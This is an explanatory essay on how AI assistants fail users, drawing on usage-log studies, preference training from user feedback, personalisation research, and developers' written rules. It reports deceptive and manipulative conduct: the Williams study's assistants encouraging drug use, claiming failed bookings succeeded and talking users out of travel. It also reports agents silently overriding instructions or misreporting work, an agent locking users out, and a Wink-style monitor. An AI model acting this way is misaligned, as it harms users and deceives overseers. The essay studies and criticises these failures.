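Code can also survive without satisfying the user. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents wrote the code together. The agent may have been more useful when it wrote nearly all the code, or users may have checked its work less closely.

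### Disliked sessions at Meta

Developers at Meta can mark a coding-agent session as liked or disliked. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, sorts the agents' misbehaviour in hundreds of disliked sessions into a short catalogue. They built it to support a system that detects such problems and sends the agent a reminder, but the catalogue also gives a failure rate that doesn't depend on users complaining.

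To get this rate, the researchers had language models look for each type of misbehaviour in about 43,000 sessions, sampled at random over five weeks. They found at least one type in 29.2% of sessions:

- The agent did not follow instructions in 15.95%.
- It repeatedly failed to use a software tool correctly in 14.02%.
- It made changes nobody had requested in 6.62%.
- It got stuck in a loop in 5.21%.

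In one example, a developer told the agent to review some code with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode. The agent registered the task and tried to do the review, but it collected the changes and read the code itself instead of using the tool the developer had chosen.

Unlike the shares in Tang's study, these are percentages of all sampled sessions. The first category is broad, covering ignored constraints and ignored feedback as well as answers that explain too much or omit a key detail. The researchers allowed up to 20% of a detector's alarms to be false, and a detector can also miss real problems. The catalogue started from sessions that someone had disliked, so it is unlikely to include types of failure that users never notice.

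The sessions also include two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus failed to follow instructions in 13.19% of sessions and Sonnet in 18.69%, but Opus got stuck in loops more often. Developers may have given the two models different work, so the gap may not come from the models alone. Still, the results are another sign that one kind of failure can become rarer while another becomes more common.

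### Vague requests in ordinary chat

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary chat, which is more typical of AI use than programmers' work with agents. It analyses 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, sampled at random from two weeks in April and May 2026. The Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions about them, which Anthropic ran through Clio, its tool for studying usage without exposing individual chats. Clio used a language model to answer the questions for each conversation and gave the researchers only totals for groups of similar conversations.

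One question was whether the conversation contained any friction, such as a misunderstanding, an incorrect answer, an unmet expectation or a failed attempt. The answer was yes in 49.7% of conversations, but the definition is broad, since a single round of clarification counts.

For the conversations with friction, the researchers then sorted the causes:

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
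|---|---|
| A vague request that the model then misread | 42.0% |
| The model alone, mostly through limited ability or invented facts | 38.6% |
| The user alone, nearly always through a vague request | 19.4% |

The most common source of friction was a vague request followed by a wrong guess from the model. It accounted for 42.0% of the conversations with friction, or about 21% of all conversations. Vague requests played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, counting those in the last row.

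This matters because the assistant has to guess whatever a vague request leaves out. Someone who asks how to thaw a chicken hasn't said whether they want two lines or a page. If the assistant guesses what most raters preferred, its answer will suit a typical user and disappoint an unusual one, even though it follows both users' instructions. However, the Stanford study doesn't show what the assistant's wrong guesses had in common, and some were probably bad guesses for any user.

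Users on Claude.ai are usually blunter than the courteous customers that language models tend to play. The classifier rated 81.5% of them as blunt, meaning that they gave terse, unsoftened commands, and only 5.6% as polite. Their requests were also usually loosely specified.

When friction occurred, 78.7% of users responded actively. About half made a direct repair by correcting the model or supplying what it lacked, and 22.3% rephrased the request. Repairs led the user and the model to work through the difficulty and make progress 61.8% of the time, and questions checking for a misunderstanding did so 67.1% of the time.

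Some narrower strategies did better still. Users who challenged the model's reasoning got a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases, those who asked for a simpler answer in 80.3%, and those who corrected a factual error in 76.8%. Rewording the same request was less reliable and was clearly unproductive in 19.8% of cases, rising to 40.4% when the user had removed an image and tried again.

The result for simpler answers is encouraging for the user who wants two lines about a frozen chicken. It suggests that when the first answer doesn't suit a user, telling the assistant what they would prefer usually works in chat. But people choose a strategy to suit the problem. Simplifying an answer is easy, whereas rewording a request won't help if the model can't do the task. The figures therefore don't show that users who reword their requests would do better to challenge the model's reasoning.

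A language model also labels which outcomes are productive, and those labels could hide sycophancy. If a user wrongly challenges a correct answer and the assistant gives way, the exchange may be labelled productive because the difficulty appears to have been resolved.

The accuracy of all these labels is uncertain. The researchers developed each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The model's labels at first matched theirs only 56% of the time, and they revised the questions until every label matched. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the questions were revised to fit those same ten conversations. The researchers couldn't check any labels on the Claude conversations, because privacy rules prevented them from reading any.

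### Looking for worsening moods

OpenAI has tried to find failures that users don't describe. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT might have caused the change. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook.

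In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake somewhere else. The user questioned this several times, and each time ChatGPT repeated its answer and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. The user was correcting a factual error and had better evidence than ChatGPT, which was relying on out-of-date sources.

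In another conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, over eight consecutive turns, even though the user said after one of these offers that they didn't want it to continue. A single offer is harmless, so a reviewer looking at one reply at a time would miss the problem. Sheahan classes the habit as only a borderline violation of the Model Spec, under a rule against redundant text, but that classification doesn't reflect how much it annoyed this user.

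A third user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether to remove certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and provided code without asking or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. A vague request followed by a wrong guess was the most common pattern in the Stanford study, though the result here was unusually severe. The code would have been correct for someone who wanted to delete the rows, which is why the user's reaction is useful evidence.

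Sheahan tested the reviewer models on conversations labelled by human experts. More capable models were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. When OpenAI applied the method to successive versions of ChatGPT, the results indicated that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5, which matched the company's own tests.

The report gives examples and comparisons but no failure rate. A worsening mood is an imperfect clue, because people become upset for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. One user grew anxious while waiting for a reply from someone they were interested in, and the reviewers discovered almost by accident that ChatGPT had been helping the user try to make that person cry. The method is also unlikely to find failures that leave the user happy.

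### What users don't write down

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that 79% of failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. They then replaced the original 2024 answers with answers from three recent models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible. This second result is an estimate of how people would behave, because no real user reacted to the new answers.

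Some kinds of failure probably go unrecorded more often than others. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to object in writing when an agent breaks a constraint or does too much, but may fix a small bug themselves. Broken constraints make up 38.33% of recorded failures, so they are probably a smaller share of all failures.

Pushback is an especially poor guide to silent overrides and sycophancy, because users affected by them can look satisfied in the log. A manager who doesn't notice that an assistant has softened a contract won't complain about it, and neither will a user whose assistant wrongly agrees that raw chicken can safely sit on the counter all day.

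Other users notice the problem and leave, and the logs may not record it. Entire.io publishes a session only if the developer saves some work from it, so *SWE-chat* contains no sessions in which the developer gave up and discarded everything. The sessions it does contain scored an average of 73.2 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if the missing sessions made up 20% of the true total and each scored zero. The Stanford study recorded restarts in under 1% of conversations with friction, but it couldn't follow users who closed the chat and opened a new one.

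Watching people work can fill in some of what logs miss. For *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers observed 19 of the company's developers as they used an agent on 33 real problems in projects they knew. They recorded the screen and asked the developers to think aloud, so they could see when someone stopped the agent, checked a change or rewrote code by hand without telling the agent. The developers solved about half the problems, and those who worked through a problem step by step did better than those who handed it over all at once. But observation also changes behaviour. The researchers asked participants to use the agent for everything if possible, because some people in the pilot study had stopped using it once they started editing by hand. In ordinary work, logs of the agent's use would not show what those people did after that point.

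None of these sources gives a failure rate for AI users in general. The developers Tang studied chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from the project that makes the recording tool. The Meta and Claude.ai samples are random, but each covers one company's product over a few weeks. Even for the same users, the failure rate depends heavily on whether a researcher counts every correction or only serious setbacks.

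Logs provide the weakest evidence about what training contributes. Tang and colleagues couldn't compare agents by underlying model because most of their logs didn't name the model, and Claude models produced nearly 95% of the labelled responses in the rest. When GPT-5.4 attributes an episode to an agent's "trained default", it is inferring a habit from a few quotations. Those quotations aren't enough to determine whether the habit came from preference training, the code the model first learned from, or the operator's instructions. To measure the effect of preference training, a company could randomly assign each user to a version of its assistant from before or after a round of that training, then compare how often people in each group had to repeat the same correction.

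## Remedies in training, written rules and product design

A user who replies "shorter, please" is judging an answer they needed, which a hired rater never does. Such replies are evidence that the assistant failed, and they could also be used to train it. Developers have also tried giving the reward model information about who is asking, writing rules about what the assistant owes its users, and building products that catch the model's remaining mistakes.

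### Learning from what users write back

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, describe a method from Meta called reinforcement learning from human interaction. They first sorted users' messages to ChatGPT in the WildChat collection. About 26.5% of messages gave feedback on an earlier request, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of what users wrote was feedback on an earlier request.

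One version of the method, *user-guided rewrites*, turns these replies into comparisons. When a user gives feedback, the model rewrites its earlier answer to account for it. The rewrite is labeled as preferred and the original as rejected. If a user responds to a page about thawing chicken with "two lines, please", the two-line rewrite is preferred to the page as an answer to the original question. The assistant can then learn to be brief with such a user before they complain.

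To know which users are "such users", the assistant needs a description of them. A language model reads each person's past conversations and writes a short summary of their preferences, called a persona. Training then uses DPO to raise

σ( λ · log[π(y⁺|x, p) / π₀(y⁺|x, p)] − λ · log[π(y⁻|x, p) / π₀(y⁻|x, p)] )

where p is the persona, y⁺ the rewrite and y⁻ the original answer, and the other symbols mean what they did before. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the assistant's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. The only addition is p, which lets the same question have different best answers for different people.

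The other version, *user-based rewards*, covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model that is given the persona scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected ones.

Users disagree a lot about what they want from an assistant, and personas could capture this. Jin and colleagues found that 49.9% of 5,000 WildChat users preferred expansive answers and 36.0% preferred concise ones, while the rest showed no clear preference. Some people wanted step-by-step reasoning for maths but quick takeaways for everyday advice.

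The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested it on conversations from 100 users. An AI judge compared its answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The table shows how often the judge preferred the Llama model's answer.

| Training | Suits the user | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the user's reply | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
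| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Rewards that use the persona | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training that used no information about the user. Rewrites made without the user's reply accounted for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained overall, and rewards that ignored the persona accounted for 15.4 of 18.8. The personal information also helped, especially in suiting answers to the user.

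When the assistant trained on guided rewrites received a persona while answering, its score for suiting the user rose from 54.6% to 62.5%, but its score for following the request fell from 45.5% to 44.5%. The same score fell by 2.1 points for the assistant trained with persona-based rewards. These drops are small, but an assistant's beliefs about a person can make it follow that person's request less closely.

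Ten people also judged 50 replies each, and preferred the two trained assistants to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Like the raters in ordinary preference training, they were judging answers to other people's requests. They compared the trained assistants only with the original Llama, so their judgments can't show how much the users' replies contributed.

The data has another weakness. Users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers replaced those answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. Some complaints may therefore not fit the answers they are now paired with.

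### The filter and the unusual user

Real replies are noisy because users contradict their earlier requests, ask for harmful things or write prompts that nobody could answer well. Guided rewrites improved the assistant by 23.4 points on the user-based test with a quality filter, but by only 2.5 points without one. The filter discards low-quality examples and any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original answer.

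This filter reintroduces the idealised user, because Jin and colleagues count "signals misaligned with common expectations" as noise, and a person with uncommon expectations sends those signals. If the reward model scores the page about chicken higher than the two lines the user asked for, the filter discards the user's correction. The persona offers some protection, since the reward model includes it in its input, but only if the persona records that the user likes brevity and the reward model gives that preference enough weight.

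However, the filter is also necessary. Suppose the user replies that raw chicken keeps well on the counter and asks for an answer that says so. A rewrite guided by this reply would endorse the false claim, and without a filter it would become an example of a better answer. The researchers' category of feedback doesn't separate complaints about taste from factual claims, so the same filter has to let unusual preferences through and keep errors out.

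An assistant trained on 1,268 users, who each contributed a few exchanges, did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from just ten users. This suggests that a lot of data from a few people is a poor substitute for data from a varied population.

### When users reward the wrong thing

The most serious objection to training on user feedback is that users sometimes approve of answers that harm them. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with small open models and simulated users in four settings:

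- a chatbot therapist talks to people about problems such as anger or drug use;
- a booking assistant has a ticketing tool that always fails;
- an adviser answers people who are curious about trying something harmful, such as smoking;
- a chatbot takes political questions from people of different persuasions.

A model playing the user rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Harmful behaviour increased sharply. The therapy assistant began to encourage heroin use and domestic violence, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

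Williams and colleagues then made a few of the simulated users gullible and the rest independent-minded. Even when only 2% were gullible, the assistant learned to behave harmfully toward them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. The researchers argue that the number of examples of gullible users matters more than their share, much as a model can learn about Paris from a tiny fraction of its training text. A product with a hundred million users could have a very large number of gullible ones.

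Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language largely missed the problem because their questions didn't seem to come from a gullible user. Adding conventional safety examples to the training rarely helped much, and sometimes improved the test scores without removing the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also had a second model veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. In the therapy setting, the second model detected most of the harm, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour. Users had rated mildly bad answers above good ones, and the assistant went on to give worse answers than any it had seen in training. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant began talking people out of wanting to travel. In one reply, it asked whether the customer was sure about New York in this weather.

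This is an extreme case of the silent override. The assistant can't provide the ticket the user asks for, so it changes what the user wants until not getting the ticket no longer counts as a failure, and the user may even leave a good rating.

These results come from simulated users whom the researchers described as gullible or independent, so the size of the effect in a real product is unknown. The models were also small and are now old. Readers of the researchers' summary asked whether tests that included each user's stored memory would expose the behaviour. One of the researchers thought such tests would catch some of it, but pointed out that vetoes applied during conversations had not blocked all of it either.

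In a related incident outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company later said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT flattered gullible people in particular, but ordinary users had evidently rewarded flattery that OpenAI didn't want.

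Jin's method learns from written replies instead of ratings, and its filter removes rewrites that look worse than the original. Neither difference fully answers the objection, because a gullible person can ask in writing for encouragement, and filtering failed in the therapy setting. Hired raters have a clear advantage here because the assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person, whereas a persona gives it that information.

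### Giving the reward model a user

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early attempt to spare the reward model from compromising between people who disagree. Their reward model takes an additional input z, a short list of numbers that describes the user's tastes:

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

Nobody tells the model what z is. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's past comparisons and estimates a range of plausible values for z. Training adjusts both networks to raise

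E[ log P(the user's choices | z) ] − KL( q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z) )

Here q is the encoder's estimate for this user and p is the starting assumption about users in general. The first term rewards descriptions that predict what the user chose. The second term measures how far q has moved from p and discourages the encoder from inferring too much from a few choices.

A model can infer a user's preference from one or two choices. Suppose 80% of users prefer a one-page answer, 20% prefer two lines, and everyone picks the length they prefer 95% of the time. Before seeing any choices, the model should give a new user a 20% chance of preferring two lines. If the user picks two lines once, that chance rises to 83%, and if they do so again, it rises to 99%.

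But the encoder can only place people within the range of tastes it saw in training, a milder form of the misspecification problem from robotics. For a user with little history, it falls back on the general assumption, which is again the majority's taste.

The personas in Jin's study also record a user's preferences, in ordinary language. They lose detail that a list of numbers might keep, but a person can read "prefers concise answers" and delete it if it is wrong. Consumer assistants with memory already store preferences in roughly this way.

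### Personalisation tested on people

Researchers usually test personalisation on invented users. A language model makes up a user with some preferences, plays that user in conversation and judges whether the assistant respected the preferences. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August), published in June 2026, split the process into three steps and had people check each one using conversations from WildChat.

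The models first listed facts and preferences that a user's conversations seemed to reveal. People judged an additional 22% of these entries doubtful or wrong when the conversations were real rather than invented. In more than half of the doubtful entries, the model had treated a single event as a lasting trait, such as listing someone as learning French because they had asked for one translation. In other cases, it recorded details of a task as facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a made-up cover letter.

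Next, the models had to select the entries relevant to a new question. People considered about 20% relevant, while the models selected between 40% and 60%. One small model selected "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, so a developer who checked one model's choices against another's would have found reassuring agreement even though the models selected too many entries.

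Finally, the models answered using only the entries that people had judged relevant. Even then, people rated 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than a generic answer from the same model. On average, personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were rated slightly better than generic ones, and those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 slightly worse. AI judges rated personalised answers higher than people did. Several open models also favoured answers that explicitly mentioned the user's interests, though these mentions made no difference to the human ratings.

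The raters in this study read other people's conversations. They might have seen no benefit in an answer that the user would have loved, and they agreed with one another only modestly. The 54.6% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often personalisation fails to help the user. The errors in the earlier steps are harder to dismiss, because a cover letter for a fictional applicant is not evidence about the user's career.

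Some of these errors looked fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the human judgements to flag unsupported entries, then had the original model revise those entries. In a trial with 250 entries, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Training also made a small model more selective about relevance. The share of its choices that people agreed with rose from 27% to 61%, but it missed about a third of the entries that people considered relevant, up from 6%.

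That last trade-off matters to unusual users. A selective assistant is less likely to mention a user's creativity in an answer about poultry, but more likely to fail to apply their preference for two-line answers. Zhang and colleagues looked only for stable preferences that don't depend on the situation, so it would be hard to record that someone wants detailed answers about maths and short ones about cooking. A simple safeguard is to always let the current request override the stored profile.

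### What developers have written down

Training data leaves the assistant's duties implicit, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have also written them out. Some of these rules explicitly cover users who disagree with the assistant.

OpenAI's Model Spec consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. Under the Spec's guideline "Highlight possible misalignments", an assistant that thinks a conversation is heading away from the user's longer-term goals should briefly note the problem, then respect the user's decision once they have understood the concern.

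*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rank of each rule. The rules against lying and sycophancy are user-level, while those about raising concerns, expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions are guidelines, which are easier to override. So an assistant can raise fewer objections when a user is clearly in a hurry, even if the user hasn't asked it to, but it shouldn't flatter users just because they seem to want it.

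Anthropic's constitution for Claude recognises a user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. Its example is a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug the programmer's way.

Microsoft joined the other two in September 2026 with a 37-page draft, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The company intends it to guide development from 2027, Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct,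 Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

Microsoft's main rules concern whether people can stop a powerful system. A model could obey every shutdown order and still soften a contract that the user wanted blunt, or give a long answer to a user who wanted a short one. Anthropic and OpenAI deal more directly with ordinary disagreement over how to do a task.

Anthropic has the most explicit rule against changing a task without saying so. Claude may decline all or part of a task and needn't always give its reasons, but it must be open about the fact that it isn't helping. It should not do something other than what the user requested unless the user asks, or present a weaker result as its best effort. The constitution calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". OpenAI lets its assistant fix small errors directly in some interactive settings if the user can clearly see what changed. In August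 2026, OpenAI also clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Microsoft's draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, which at least favours a visible failure.

If AlShikh's grading is sound, Claude Opus 5.5 broke Anthropic's rule in many of his work orders, so writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. But a published rule lets users and researchers test the model against it, and it makes a silent change a fault by the company's own standard.

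### Objecting out loud

There are good reasons for an assistant to sometimes decline requests. The robotics theory showed that a machine with a correct model of a person can serve them better than one that always obeys. People also ask for things that would hurt somebody else. And the simulated therapy patients rewarded a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so an assistant that did whatever its users approved of would be dangerous to some of them.

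None of this justifies secretly acting on an objection. The user may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that both companies have already agreed to the harsh payment terms. If the assistant says the terms look severe, the user can explain. If it silently changes them instead, it doesn't learn that its guess was wrong, and the user is left responsible for a document they never approved.

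Assistants that act against their users also create a security risk. The forum post *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, November 2026) discusses agents that go beyond refusing, for example by locking a user out of their own system. An attacker could exploit this behavior with a planted file or a crafted email that makes an innocent user look guilty. The same attack would work on an assistant that quietly weakens documents. Someone who wanted gaps in a company's contracts would only need to make its managers look like the kind of people whose contracts the assistant weakens.

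hadad also worries about what the behaviour teaches the model. Training an agent to sabotage the person it works for when it judges this warranted may produce a trait that spreads beyond the cases its designers intended. Determined criminals can isolate their agents from anything the agents might damage, so legitimate users would suffer most. hadad recommends that the assistant stop and tell the user, and that any further action, such as closing an account, be left to the provider.

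These arguments are strongest for lockouts, which do immediate harm. Some readers will think a softened clause is too minor to compare. The best argument for secrecy is that an open refusal helps a malicious user find a phrasing that works, but an assistant can refuse without explaining which rule it applied. The user then learns only that the work isn't done, which is what a legitimate user most needs to know.

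An assistant can also be too open about its reservations. Someone who asked for two lines doesn't want a third about those reservations, and someone who sees a warning on every draft will soon stop reading the warnings. An assistant should therefore object once, in proportion to the risk, and drop the matter when the user has decided.

### Asking, disclosing and undoing

A product can prevent many overrides by having the assistant ask before it guesses. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do:

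ask if (chance of a wrong guess) × (cost of a wrong guess) > cost of the question

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a user wants a full page about chicken. If a wrong guess wastes 30 seconds, the expected loss is 6 seconds, so a question that takes 10 seconds to answer isn't worth asking. If the assistant is 80% sure that the user wants an Excel macro to delete whole rows, and a wrong guess would destroy two hours of work, the expected loss is 24 minutes and the assistant should ask. The assistant didn't ask the user in OpenAI's logs who lost their data.

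Preference training probably makes assistants ask clarifying questions too rarely. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users pushed back on Claude Code's work far more often than Claude Code asked them a question. A rater who compares single replies sees a question beside several complete answers, but doesn't see the better answer it would have led to. Training on whole conversations removes this disadvantage for questions, because the later answer is judged too.

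The assistant can often state its assumption instead of asking a question. A warning such as "This deletes whole rows, so save a copy first" takes the user a few seconds and shows them the assistant's guess before it does any damage. A single OpenAI guideline tells the assistant both to state assumptions and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

Disclosure is harder when the assistant has departed from a clear instruction. In an existing document, software can highlight every change without relying on the model to report it. A new contract has no earlier version to compare it with, so the product needs to list the user's instructions and check the draft against each one. The drafting model is a poor choice for this check because agents often misreport their own work. A separate model would do better, unless it also favors softer contracts and approves the change as an improvement.

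For agents, Google Cloud has proposed grouping actions so that a user can reverse the whole group. This would have helped the developer in Tang's study whose agent recreated a user database, if the system had kept a copy. Undo controls are especially useful for preferences because users often discover what they want only after seeing what they got. But undo controls can't recall an email, and users won't undo a softened clause they haven't noticed.

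Asking for approval before each action is also only a partial remedy. Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned about approval fatigue, in which people confirm repeated prompts without reading them. Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. They seem to prefer watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

### Automatic recovery at Meta

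Meta's Wink system is meant to correct a coding agent before the user has to. At regular intervals, a second model checks the agent's session for the kinds of misbehaviour that Meta's researchers had catalogued, and inserts a correction into the agent's conversation if it finds any. The agent keeps working during these checks, so they don't slow it down.

Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered from 90.9% of problems in sessions that needed one correction and 79.1% in sessions that needed several. For departures from the developer's instructions, the rates were 87.8% and 78.5%. An AI judge counted a problem as solved if it didn't recur in the next 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. These figures have no comparison group, and some agents had already recovered before a late correction arrived.

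Two experiments give a better idea of what Wink itself contributed. In a random sample of sessions, the researchers ran the detector without giving the agent corrections. It found a problem in 18.6% of its checks, compared with 15.1% in sessions where the agent received corrections. They then turned on the full system for half of their users' traffic for 15 days. Developers in that half intervened 4.2% less often per session, and the agents used 5.3% less text.

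The system therefore helps, but the 4.2% reduction is much smaller than a 90% recovery rate would suggest. The experiment included many sessions where nothing went wrong, which dilutes the effect. Developers also intervene for reasons Wink isn't designed to detect, and an agent may satisfy the judge without satisfying the developer. When recovery failed, the most common reason, in 37% of the cases the researchers examined, was that the agent ignored the second model's correction, much as agents can ignore corrections from users.

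Users can't see Wink's corrections, which is convenient when it fixes a broken tool call but a drawback when an instruction is in dispute. If the detector misunderstands what the developer wanted, it may steer a compliant agent away from the request, and the developer will see the agent change course for no apparent reason. Showing a short note whenever Wink corrects how the agent follows instructions would fix this with little downside.

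Nanda and colleagues note that a correction sometimes leads the agent to stop and ask the developer for guidance, and they regard the extra turn as justified but not ideal. A team that rewarded its system only for reducing interventions would discourage those questions. It would also count a silent override as a success if the developer never noticed it.

### Separating taste from fact

A developer can make an assistant defer more to users about the length of its answers without making it agree with false claims, such as that chicken is safe to store on the counter. Ordinary preference data doesn't seem to teach this distinction. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, training on it made the model give more weight to what the user said in general. Attempts to reduce sycophancy can also make a model reject valid corrections.

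Developers could sort users' replies before training on them. They could turn complaints about length, tone or format into training comparisons without requiring a general reward model's approval, so that unusual tastes weren't filtered out. They would use claims about the world only if those claims passed a check against a reliable source. Jin and colleagues didn't try this, but their data already contains both kinds of reply.

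The sorting would be difficult. A user might write, "Cut the part about bacteria, it's nonsense." The user can decide whether to include the passage, but its accuracy doesn't depend on what the user wants. Other claims concern facts that the user can see and the assistant can't, such as which command line is installed or whether the ground has just shaken. Reference books don't cover these, so the assistant should usually believe the user or look for itself.

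Assistants should also refuse to satisfy some preferences. The patients in the therapy simulation who wanted encouragement to take drugs were stating a preference, so they made no factual error. Users are the authority on what they want, but an assistant isn't obliged to provide it. When it refuses, it should do so openly, so that users know which request it has turned down.

The assistant doesn't need to refuse most mixed corrections. It can cut the passage about bacteria and answer in the two lines the user asked for, while still telling them to thaw the chicken in the fridge.
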